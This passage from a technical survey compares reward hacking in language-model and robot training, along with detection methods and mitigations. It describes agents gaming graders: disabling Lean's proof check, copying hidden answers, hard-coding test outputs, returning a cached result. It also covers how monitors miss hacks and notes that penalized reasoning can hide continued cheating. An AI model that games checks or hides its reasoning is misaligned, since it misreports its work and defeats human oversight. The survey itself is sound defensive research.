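Pretraining may explain the wider misconduct. In the text a model learns from, people who cheat often also lie and cover things up, so the model may learn to associate these behaviors. Rewarding one would then make the others more likely. Golechha and colleagues describe this as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

The gradients used earlier for accepted errors make the idea more precise. Let $s_h$ be the gradient direction for an exploit $h$, and $s_b$ the one for some other behavior $b$, such as lying to a supervisor. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ and gives the exploit a positive weight $A$, the log-probability of $b$ changes by approximately

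$\eta A\,(s_h \cdot s_b)$.

If the two directions are unrelated, the product is zero and rewarding the exploit does not change how likely lying is. If pretraining has linked them, the product is positive, and each rewarded exploit also makes lying a little more likely. We can't tell from the formula which case holds for a given model.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding an exploit can change a model's other behavior. As Yudelson and Ivanov recount, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code, and the models began giving malicious advice and saying that humans should be enslaved. Telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misconduct in MacDiarmid's experiments, but Golechha's results with it were less clear.

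Yudelson and Ivanov's own results are harder to explain this way. Both of their models became misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples, so they can generalize from bad behavior to misalignment, but rewarding exploits did not have this effect. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to strengthen the link by adding a prompt that called cheating a clear sign of "a broken, misaligned model". Cheating fell for a while and then returned, and nothing else changed. They suspect that synthetic documents matter because training on them leads a model to treat separate exploits as a single bad trait.

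Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also criticize the evidence from fine-tuning in *An Emergent Mirage*. They reproduced the basic effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier research had reported that a little further training quickly reverses the misconduct, but this reversal mostly disappeared once they controlled for response length. Changes inside the network that others had taken as a sign of misalignment did not consistently match behavior.

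The mechanism is therefore plausible. The evidence for it is reasonable when models learn from bad examples or from documents about cheating, but weak for reinforcement learning without either.

### Robots

A controller for a single task has no associations between an exploit and other kinds of behavior. Two numbers determined the entire gait of Mouret's quadruped, so a gait that exploited the simulator's friction could not make the robot deceptive. The same exploit can appear in a new setting, but only within the same task. For example, Luo's arm opened the wrong drawer on real hardware as well as in simulation.

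The answer is less clear for VLA policies, because they start from networks trained on large amounts of text and images. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether rewarding an exploit changes a VLA policy's other behavior. The closest work is probably *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), but narrow fine-tuning differs from rewarding an exploit.

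Two papers give reason to expect a weaker effect in robot control than in language models. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on robot demonstrations progressively overwrites what the network learned in pretraining. This might erase any link it learned between cheating and lying. Even if the link survives, it might not affect how the robot moves, because *RoboAlign* (2026) reports that better reasoning in words doesn't guarantee better low-level actions.

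The effect on other behavior may also depend on the kind of exploit. Plenty of text describes rigging a test as dishonest, but a robot that opens the wrong drawer looks clumsy. If a rewarded exploit changes other behavior through associations learned in pretraining, rewarding the drawer mistake might make a VLA policy more careless with other objects but no less honest.

Luo's design would be a good way to find out. Engineers could repeat the drawer experiment with copies of one VLA policy, then compare the two groups on tasks neither had practiced. They could count wrong-object failures and broken safety rules and, if the policy can still produce text, ask it questions. Comparing rare failures takes thousands of rollouts, so starting in simulation would make sense.

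## What makes an exploit visible

An exploit earns a high reward by definition, so the training reward can't reveal it. Finding one requires evidence that wasn't used in training. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, the simulator provided this evidence by recording how far each drawer moved, while the reward models received only camera images.

| Setting | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
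| Robots | Simulator state | Errors in the physics, and outcomes nobody thought to measure |
| Robots | Video | Forces, and anything hidden from the camera |
| Robots | Hardware trials after training in simulation | Exploits that also work on hardware |
| Language models | Transcript of messages, commands and outputs | What the scoring software did |
| Language models | Hidden tests | Correct answers obtained by cheating |
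| Language models | Written reasoning | Exploits the model never mentions |

### What robots leave behind

Simulator state is exact, but engineers have to decide what to measure. Luo's team counted a wrong-object failure only when the task failed, which left out rollouts where the arm opened both drawers. When they counted every rollout that opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the increase under Robometer was 15.7 percentage points instead of 10.9.

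Video is less precise, but a person needs no training to see that an arm has opened the wrong drawer. Watching the video is less useful when a world model generated it. Wan and colleagues describe a test in which one verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between generated video and recordings of the same tasks. The test's developers attribute the difference to artifacts in the generated video.

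A hardware trial exposes exploits of the simulator, but it exposes a flawed reward only if someone also checks what the robot did. For example, the policies trained on Robometer still opened the wrong drawer on the physical arm. Performance on hardware can also drop for reasons unrelated to an exploit, such as a draining battery.

### What language models leave behind

A coding agent's transcript contains every command it ran and every output it received, and anyone can search it later. But it doesn't show how the scoring software prepared its inputs or where the reward came from. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) recorded both in the software that runs the tests, then tried to distinguish runs that used an exploit from runs that only had one available. Their system was right 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a detector that read only transcripts.

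Two reported runs earned the full reward of 1.00. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean. It changed a setting in its source files to turn off Lean's central proof check, then submitted an invalid proof. The scoring program ran in a separate environment that the agent couldn't edit, but it rebuilt the project from the submitted files, including the setting that disabled the check.

In the other run, the agent had to group telecom records that referred to the same entity. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Another agent did the same task honestly and received the same reward, so the scores don't distinguish the two runs.

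Hidden tests catch programs that work only on the visible tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query.

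The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of test inputs instead of a compiler.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. As Khalifa and colleagues point out, a program that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may be an honest attempt with a bug. Zhao's team also found larger gaps in weaker models, which fits honest failure at least as well as cheating. Hidden tests can also miss real exploits. The copied telecom answers would pass every hidden test because they were correct.

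Developers can also have another language model read the transcripts. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public datasets into a shared benchmark for such monitors. Robotics has no shared benchmark of how easily policies can exploit its verifiers, according to Wan and colleagues, so the developers of each reward model report on it themselves.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined 34 transcripts for each monitor and found that monitors often missed a hack when the user in the transcript had accepted the solution, or when the monitor relied on the agent's own account. Monitors that quoted the suspicious code did better.

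### Planting exploits in advance

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by planting an exploit and recording whether a model uses it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues added a simulated file system to 21 text games. Depending on the game, the file system contained the solution, source code with a bug the player could exploit, or a file that exposed or altered the opponent's instructions. The software automatically flagged each use of an exploit.

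On average, the 12 models exploited the bug in 34.8% of runs, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, opened the solution file in 12.7% and altered the instructions in 3.8%. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of its runs, so a test with only the solution file would have found no cheating. In a separate experiment with ten-game runs, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

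The automatic flag reliably records what the model did, but a flagged model was not always cheating, because reading the solution file is enough to trigger the flag. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also plants optional shortcuts, but in machine learning tasks, and it uses language models to judge whether a run's improvement was legitimate.

Planting doesn't work for every exploit. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a model asked to support a claim can always invent a reference, so there is nothing to plant. Researchers have to audit the answers afterward, and audits can be wrong.

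In Luo's drawer task, the partly open upper drawer works much like an exploit planted for a robot. Engineers could add similar ones to other simulated tasks.

### Why averages hide exploits

On the drawer task, Robometer ranked successes above failures with an accuracy of .850, where .5 is chance. Its accuracy was only .539 against wrong-object failures, compared with .914 against other failures. The overall accuracy was high because the other failures were far more common.

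The result therefore depends on both the policy and the reward model. With the same two accuracies, it would be .727 if half of the failures had involved the wrong drawer and .914 if none had. A clumsy policy can make a reward model look better because most of the policy's failures are easy to recognize.

The effect was stronger for the warm-start policy, which already had some training on learned rewards. Luo's team collected 20,992 rollouts from this policy and the policies trained from it. Robometer's accuracy was .813 overall but .372 against wrong-object failures, which is worse than chance. Of the 16 rollouts with the highest scores, 13 were wrong-object failures, so anyone who watched those 16 videos would have noticed the problem.

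Accuracy on wrong-object failures isn't enough to predict what training will do. In the drawer runs where training could only choose among fixed noise patterns, accuracy at telling successes from wrong-object failures had a correlation of only .10 with the change in wrong-object failures. That change had a correlation of .80 with how much wrong-object failures outscored the average rollout.

### A check before training

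Luo and colleagues turned that comparison of averages into a check that engineers can run before any training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each rollout a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the proposed reward.
4. Compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

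The check took 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Its predictions held in all nine studies, and the team made seven of the nine predictions before training. The table shows the four drawer studies in which the check predicted a problem. The last column compares the increase in wrong-object failures with the increase under the simulator's own reward.

| Reward | Average score, wrong-object failures | Average score, all rollouts | Extra wrong-object failures |
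|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | .61 | .32 | 9.2 points |
| RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | 9.7 points |
| Robometer's published recipe | .70 | .63 | 9.2 points |
| Robometer, warm start | .70 | .34 | 5.3 points |

The check predicts the direction of the change but not its size. The published recipe has the smallest difference between the two averages, yet its effect is about as large as that of the other rewards from the same starting policy. (The scores aren't all on the same scale, which may explain part of this.)

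On hardware, no simulator can supply the labels, but a person can label the single set of trials by watching the videos. Luo's team scored its 120 trials of the starting policy on the physical arm. Wrong-object failures had an average score of .59, compared with .10 for all trials, so the check would have given warning of the problem on the physical arm too.

Nine correct predictions are good evidence, although they come from only two tasks. The check also works only if engineers name the exploit in advance and the starting policy produces it at least occasionally, so it can't detect exploits that first appear during training. Even if an exploit occurs in 1% of rollouts, a set of 120 has about a 30% chance of containing no examples.

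### Verifiers held out from training

Engineers can look for exploits during training by scoring the same rollouts with verifiers the policy never trained on. Wan and colleagues propose reporting the ratio

$\dfrac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$,

where $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the rise in the training verifier's average score and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ is the rise in the score from a panel of held-out verifiers. Suppose the training verifier's score goes from 0.40 to 0.80 and the panel's from 0.35 to 0.45. The ratio is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so the panel confirms a quarter of the gain. A ratio of 1 would confirm all of it and 0 none, while a negative ratio would mean that the panel's score fell as the reward rose.

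The ratio uses averages, so it can miss an exploit that grows alongside success. The drawer results show this if the simulator's success label is used in place of the panel. Training on Robometer raised Robometer's score by 0.137 and true success by 0.102, a ratio of 0.74. From the warm start, training raised the score by 0.061 and true success by 0.084, a ratio of about 1.4. By this measure the whole gain was real, yet wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points.

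Wan and colleagues also suggest giving the panel only the rollouts that the training verifier passed, and reporting how many the panel rejects. This would work better in the drawer task, because the panel would reject wrong-object failures that had high scores.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used a similar measure for language models in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a training verifier decided which criteria an answer met. Three stronger models judged the same answers by the same rubric, but their judgments did not affect training.

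When GPT-4o-mini was the training verifier, the reward it gave rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and leveled off. Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly received credit. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger training verifier, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

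A panel that is always stricter than the training verifier can still reveal an exploit because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes, a fixed bias can't make the panel's score fall while the training verifier's rises. Mistakes that the panel shares with the training verifier are more serious. Even after training with the stronger verifier, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubric largely failed to penalize those declines.

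A robot panel could fail in the same way. In the drawer task, RoboReward-8B gave failures involving the wrong object the same average score as successes, so it would be a poor check on a policy trained with Robometer.

Panels are also expensive, so Mahmoud's team tried a signal that doesn't need one. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the software measures how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, it stopped shrinking partway through training. In every run, the smallest difference came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show that the panel's score had peaked.

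### Predicting when hacking will begin

Luo's check predicts whether an exploit will grow, and *SIMHACK* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the onset of hacking in a coding model's training, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts contain a hack.

SimHack simulates training without running a language model. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws a batch of outcomes, then updates the probabilities using rules fitted to real training runs. A hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of possible onset times for hacking.

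Deng's team fitted SimHack to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training setups that weren't used in the fitting. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was .85. Predictions based on five real runs of each setup were less accurate for its other runs, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of .67. The starting rate of hacking didn't predict the onset well on its own, since some policies that hacked more at first took longer to reach it.

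SimHack needs earlier runs on problems from the same pool and a detector that already recognizes the exploit, so it can't warn of an unfamiliar exploit. The 50% threshold for the start of hacking is also high. Wrong-object failures reached about 25% in the main drawer experiment, so by that threshold hacking never began there.

The method would be hard to use with physical robots. Ten reference runs as long as Luo's would take one robot 35 days at one minute per rollout. The runs would be much more manageable in simulation.

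### Written reasoning

Many language models reason in writing before they act. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploit episodes from models that expose this reasoning included an explicit rationale. The rationales usually described the exploit as a practical choice. One model found a metadata folder beside the logs and wrote that checking it first would be "much more efficient" than scanning the logs. A monitor that looked only for admissions of cheating could easily miss these rationales.

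A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss the remaining 28% of episodes. Thaman could still identify them from the log of commands and file accesses.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether a monitor that already sees a model's actions catches more hacks when it also sees the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 read transcripts of hacks on coding tasks, with and without the reasoning. At a 2% false alarm rate, they caught the same share of hacks either way. The reasoning might matter more for exploits that leave less evidence in the code.

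Penalizing a model for reasoning that a monitor flags can teach it to stop showing that reasoning while it continues to cheat.

Some VLA policies write a plan before they move. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested whether this plan affects a simulated robot's actions. They changed the object named in the instruction and let the policy plan from the altered version, which lowered success on the original task by 85.8 percentage points. When they kept the altered instruction but inserted the plan the policy writes for the correct one, success recovered by 47.8 points. Changing only the plan, with the correct instruction in place, lowered success by 20.8 points.

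Because the robot's actions depend partly on its written plan, an engineer can read the plan to learn something about what the robot will do. But reinforcement learning may improve the actions without improving the plan. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 examples. Its predicted path often improved even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues add that a plan can match the action perfectly and still be a rationalization.

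*Do What You Say* (2025) argues that a policy's written plans are often correct and that the main difficulty is getting the policy to follow them. In the drawer task, a policy could write "open the middle drawer" and then open the upper one. Comparing the video with either the plan or the instruction would catch this. The plan would be more informative if it named the upper drawer, because that would suggest the policy had misunderstood the instruction.

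None of these three papers tested whether plans reveal reward hacking. A coding agent can read its tests and write about how to get around them. A robot policy that receives only images and an instruction is unlikely to mention its reward model, so its plans probably offer much weaker evidence of an exploit.

### Which setting is easier to inspect

A single robot rollout is usually easier to judge than a single language model output. Most people can tell which drawer an arm opened, but the raters in Wen's study accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after the model was trained. Zhao and colleagues also point out that coding agents can write more code than any developer can review.

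Even specialists can miss an exploit in code. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a blog post from 2025, describes an agent that Sakana AI built to speed up programs for graphics processors. The test ran the original program first, which left the correct answer in memory. One of the agent's programs did no computation and returned that answer. Sakana missed the exploit, and outside researchers found it after the company released the code.

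The same case shows an advantage of text, since the researchers could examine and rerun exactly what the agent had written. When engineers learn of a new exploit, they can search every old transcript for it and run a new test on every old program, but they can't go back and film a physical robot's past trials from another angle. Wan and colleagues explain that checking a physical task is harder and slower than checking mathematics or code, because success has to be inferred from imperfect sensors and every trial takes real time. Simulated robots avoid most of these problems, as long as the simulator models the physics accurately.

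Exploits are therefore easier to see in language models than in robots when a program can check both the result and how the model got it. They are easier to see in robots when the outcome is obvious to a person but hard to write down as a rule. The advantage of text may shrink as models improve, because their code will probably become harder to understand, whereas judging which drawer is open won't get harder as robot policies improve. A commenter on the 2025 post thought people could still spot most hacks in code with enough effort, because models weren't yet far better than people at programming.

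## Mitigations that change the reward or the check

Once engineers know about an exploit, they can change the reward or the check so that the exploit no longer scores well. To do this reliably, they need information that the original check didn't use, so more verdicts from the same check don't help. Engineers can't use the training record alone to identify wrong answers that the check accepted. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on that record can guarantee fewer of these errors without losing correct answers.

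Moya's team audited some of the accepted answers for correctness and used these outside labels to adjust training. Accepted errors became less common and correct answers more common, both in small decision problems and in a language model. Audits are expensive, so most of the methods below use cheaper information.

### Scoring a changed copy of the outcome

Robometer rewarded the arm for opening the wrong drawer because the images showed a drawer opening. Luo and colleagues removed that evidence. After each simulated rollout, their software does the following:

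1. It restores the simulator's state at each of the eight moments that Robometer sees.
2. It puts every object the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, and leaves the robot and the named object alone.
3. It renders the eight images again, and Robometer scores them with the same instruction.

If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer back where it began and the middle drawer still closed. If the arm opened the middle drawer, the images barely change. On the starting policy's rollouts, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The check before training therefore predicted that wrong-object failures would no longer grow.

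The table shows the results for the drawer and for the stacking arrangement in which ordinary Robometer training had raised decoy stacks to 69%.

| Training reward | Stacking: success | Stacking: decoy | Drawer: success | Drawer: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19% | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| New images, objects put back | 82% | 0% | 31% | 16% |
| New images, objects left alone | 8% | 59% | 28% | 26% |
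| No reward if an unnamed object moved | Not reported | Not reported | 5% | 6% |

Re-rendering the images alone made no difference, so the benefit came from putting the objects back. The simpler rule in the last row keeps Robometer's score only if no unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. It failed because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer. Luo's team also considered subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction. That difference was higher for the success than for the wrong-object failure in only 19% of pairs.

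On the physical arm, policies trained in simulation on the new reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training, and succeeded about as often. The training needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, because nobody can put a real drawer back and film the same movement again. The method removes credit only for moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. An arm that pushed a can when the designers wanted it lifted would keep its score, because the instruction names the can.

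Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used a similar idea on the logic puzzles where models list labels instead of stating a rule. Each puzzle describes some trains, and the model has to work out what makes a train eastbound. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", while an exploit might be "train0 is eastbound". Their check renames all the trains and cars, keeps the colors and other attributes, and tests the same answer on the renamed puzzle. The rule still works, but the list fails because there is no longer a train0. Renaming also catches lists written as rules, such as one that calls a train eastbound if it contains any of several cars identified by name.

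Helff's team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary check and the other by the check on renamed puzzles. In the ordinary run, the two checks gave similar rewards until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept rising while the reward on renamed puzzles leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run trained with renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

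This is one comparison on one kind of puzzle, and renaming stops only answers that depend on names. A model could still describe each eastbound train by its own combination of colors and lengths, which would pass both checks without capturing the intended rule. For code, the closest equivalent is probably generating new test inputs for every attempt, which would make the hard-coded sorting function fail.

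Both experiments change something that shouldn't matter and test whether the score drops. The idea has therefore worked in both settings, although neither team tried its method in the other setting. It is much easier to apply to text, because renaming takes a computer almost no time and needs no simulator.

### Hardening the check

A more direct approach is to close the gaps that agents exploit. Thaman made a hardened version of the benchmark that hides files the agent doesn't need, protects the files involved in grading, rejects badly formatted output, verifies each step and randomizes intermediate results. Across all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%. Task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%.

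Strict formats and protected files cut exploits by 41.5% on their own, and hiding files cut them by 36.9%. The full set of changes cut exploits about twice as much as either, so the changes apparently blocked different exploits. SWE-bench also keeps test files where an agent can read them, so the original version wasn't unusually weak. But Thaman tested finished models, and a policy in training has many more attempts to find any remaining gaps. Thaman also expects diminishing returns from hardening as models find subtler exploits.

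Developers can look for some gaps in a check before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the check, which means running it on many generated inputs to find incorrect ones it accepts. For example, a code check that treats printed output as proof of a working program will accept a program that just prints the expected answer.

For robots, hardening the check usually means measuring more. A second camera can expose a claw that only appears to hold an object, and a stricter goal condition can cover the whole rollout instead of its last moment. Rules written in temporal logic can return a margin instead of a pass or fail. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 m of a table. Closing at 0.1 m gives a margin of 0.15 m, and closing at 0.3 m gives −0.05 m.

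In simulation, engineers can use this margin as a reward, so the policy gets useful feedback before its first success. But the margin is also a new proxy, because it is largest when the gripper closes right at the table, which the rule never required. On hardware, the robot would have to use its sensors to estimate the distance.

Gumbsch and colleagues hardened a visual check without adding a sensor. The vision-language model that judged their simulated robots often called a task complete too early, so they rewrote its instruction. They cut three demonstrations into clips ending at successive moments and labeled each clip by whether the task was complete by then. A second model looked at the judge's mistakes and proposed a new instruction, which the software kept if it raised

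$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$.

Because the weight is small, the score depends almost entirely on avoiding false positives. An instruction that made the judge reject everything would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the team ran the search ten times and kept the best result. The new instructions were much more specific, requiring, for example, that a mug be "fully under the coffee machine".

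The table shows the judge's errors on clips of a robot moving a can. The last column is $J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$, the measure used earlier for how much a check's reward favors correct answers.

| Instruction | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Rewritten | 0% | 31.2% | 0.69 |

By this measure the rewritten instruction is slightly worse, but policies trained with it did clearly better. $J$ treats both kinds of error alike, whereas a policy can learn to produce failures that the judge accepts and gains nothing from successes that it rejects. (The percentages come from clips of demonstrations, so they could be different on a policy's own rollouts.)

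The method also worked on a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, the success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction, and similar to the rate with a manually defined success criterion.

However, every failure in the clips shows the arm doing the right task but not finishing it. None shows the arm handling the wrong object, so the clips give the search no basis for adding wording to rule that out. The same search could plausibly improve the instructions given to a language model that judges text, but Gumbsch's team tested it only on robots.

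### Combining several reward models

Engineers can also train several reward models from different random seeds and compare their scores. The scores tend to be close for answers similar to those in the training data, where the data largely determines the score, and to differ for unfamiliar answers. A large difference is therefore a sign that at least one score is wrong.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two cautious ways of combining reward model scores in language model training. As *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes them, one takes the lowest score and the other penalizes variance. The scores below are invented to show the difference.

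| Answer | Scores from three models | Average | Average minus variance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| Exploit that fools two models | 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.3 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

A plain average favors the exploit that fools two models, while both cautious rules favor the good answer. None of the three rules helps against an exploit that fools every model.

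*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that combining an ensemble's scores cautiously can substantially reduce overoptimization, especially when some training labels are wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles work better when their members differ from pretraining onward than when they differ only in fine-tuning. But several exploits still worked against the more varied ensembles, because all the members made similar mistakes.

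Adding members doesn't solve this. If each of $n$ models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \dfrac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$.

With a correlation of 0.5, ten models reduce the variance to 55% of its original value, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%.

The drawer experiment suggests that robot reward models have the same problem. On the starting policy's rollouts, averaging Robometer's and RoboReward-8B's scores would give 0.78 for wrong-object failures and about 0.56 for all rollouts. By Luo and colleagues' rule, training on that average should still make the exploit more common, even though different teams built the two models. Using the lower of the two scores for each rollout might work better, but these averages aren't enough to tell.

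Robotics researchers have also used disagreement to deal with errors in learned simulators. Wan and colleagues describe MOPO, which trains several networks to predict what will happen next and lowers the reward where their predictions are uncertain. This penalty discourages a policy from relying on the simulator's errors, but it doesn't correct a flawed reward.

### Rewarding progress

A pass-or-fail reward gives a policy no learning signal until its first success, so engineers often reward progress along the way. This can create new exploits. Suppose a robot earns one point for each centimeter it moves a mug toward a coaster and loses nothing for moving it away. The robot can earn 10 points each time it pushes the mug 10 cm forward and pulls it back, without ever finishing the task. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic trap" for rewards that make intermediate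 steps more attractive than the task itself.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution, potential-based shaping. Each state $s$ gets a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be the estimated progress so far. On top of the task's own reward $r_t$, each step earns $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, the total is

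$\displaystyle\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$.

Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designers set the potential to zero at the end of every rollout, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That term depends only on where the rollout started, so all policies keep their order. Without discounting, moving the mug forward now earns 10 points and moving it back loses 10. Without the zero at the end, a robot that left the mug halfway would keep its points for half the distance.

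The result holds even if the potential is badly wrong. A progress model that overrated the wrong drawer could slow learning or mislead the policy for a while, but it couldn't make opening that drawer the best policy. However, shaping also preserves any flaws in the task's own reward. If a faulty detector determines whether the task succeeded, the policy can still exploit it.

Robometer's published recipe has this problem, and it isn't potential-based either. Each step carries a penalty of one point minus the current progress estimate until Robometer detects success. In the drawer experiments with a frozen policy, Luo's team found that Robometer detected success at step 236 of 300 on average for wrong-object failures and at step 295 for successes, so opening the wrong drawer ended the penalties sooner.

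Shaping also helps only if training gives credit to individual steps. In the version of GRPO that Li and colleagues used, all eight attempts start from the same situation and each gets a single score. Shaping would subtract the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from every score, and subtracting the group's average would cancel it, so the weights would be the same as without shaping.

Tan's team combined a form of reward shaping that keeps the best policy unchanged with a progress model trained on about 3,400 hours of video. The model uses images from several cameras, including close-up views from the robot's wrist, because a single camera can miss small but important details. It estimates each change relative to the progress that remains. Going from 40% to 70%, for example, counts as half of the remaining 60%. Chaining these estimates always keeps the total between 0% and 100%.

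The method also includes an optional safeguard against situations unlike the training data. The model estimates progress once by comparing the current images with the start and once by comparing them with the goal. The further apart the two estimates are, the less the software trusts them. Its weight is

$w = e^{-\alpha\Delta^2}$,

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the estimates divided by their average, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. With $\alpha = 1$, estimates of 0.60 and 0.65 get a weight of 0.99, while estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 get 0.24. This is a small ensemble inside one model, and it has the usual weakness that an error shared by both estimates goes unnoticed.

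Tan and colleagues adapted the model to a new task with one demonstration, then raised a policy's success rate from near zero to 95% in about 150 rollouts, or roughly an hour of robot time. This shows that the whole system learns quickly, but it doesn't show how many exploits the shaping or the safeguard prevented.

Suppose a reward model scores each step of written reasoning, such as one line of a calculation, and training adds up the scores. Ten steps at 0.9 earn 9 points and five earn 4.5, so a model can gain by padding its answer. With shaping, the potential could be the estimated chance that the partial solution leads to a correct answer, and padding would add nothing to the total. The proof applies equally to robots and text, but the practical benefit could differ because a language model's progress is fully visible in the text so far, while a robot's has to be estimated from images.

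### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward function. In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 takes the simulator's code and a task description and writes several candidate rewards as Python programs. The software trains a policy on each one and ranks the policies by a separate measure of task performance. GPT-4 then revises the best reward, and the cycle repeats. The resulting rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one group and on 15 of 20 in another, although most correlated only weakly with the human-written ones.

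The ranking protects against some exploits because a policy that earns a high reward without doing the task does badly on the separate measure, and the search drops that reward. But the search can exploit gaps in the measure. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, point out that a simulated robot can often perform better by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. Because safety terms such as a torque penalty can lower performance, the search tends to favor rewards without them. Christiano's team also removed a torque penalty, but they did so because raters couldn't see torque.

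Ma's team told the language model to include terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable behavior in the reward from the start, so that it could balance them against the other terms. They chose this over adding safety terms to the finished reward by hand, partly because too large a penalty can make a robot too cautious to do the task.

On a physical four-legged robot, the resulting policies walked 34% faster and 20% farther than policies trained with a human-designed setup. A robot hand turned a cube almost four times as much in the same time. The language model had also chosen the ranges for domain randomization, so these gains can't be attributed to the safety terms alone. The search still ranks rewards by simulated task performance, so it favors straining the motors whenever that improves performance. Adding torque to the ranking measure would address the cause more directly.

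Developers could use the same loop for language models by having one model write unit tests or grading criteria, training a policy on each version, and ranking the policies with trusted tests. This is plausible, but these robot experiments don't show that it would work, and each round would require several training runs. The loop gives much less protection without the ranking. Wan and colleagues describe Code-as-Monitor, in which a model writes checks for a robot to use while it works. The system tests that each check runs, but not that it matches the task, so a check that monitored the wrong drawer would pass.

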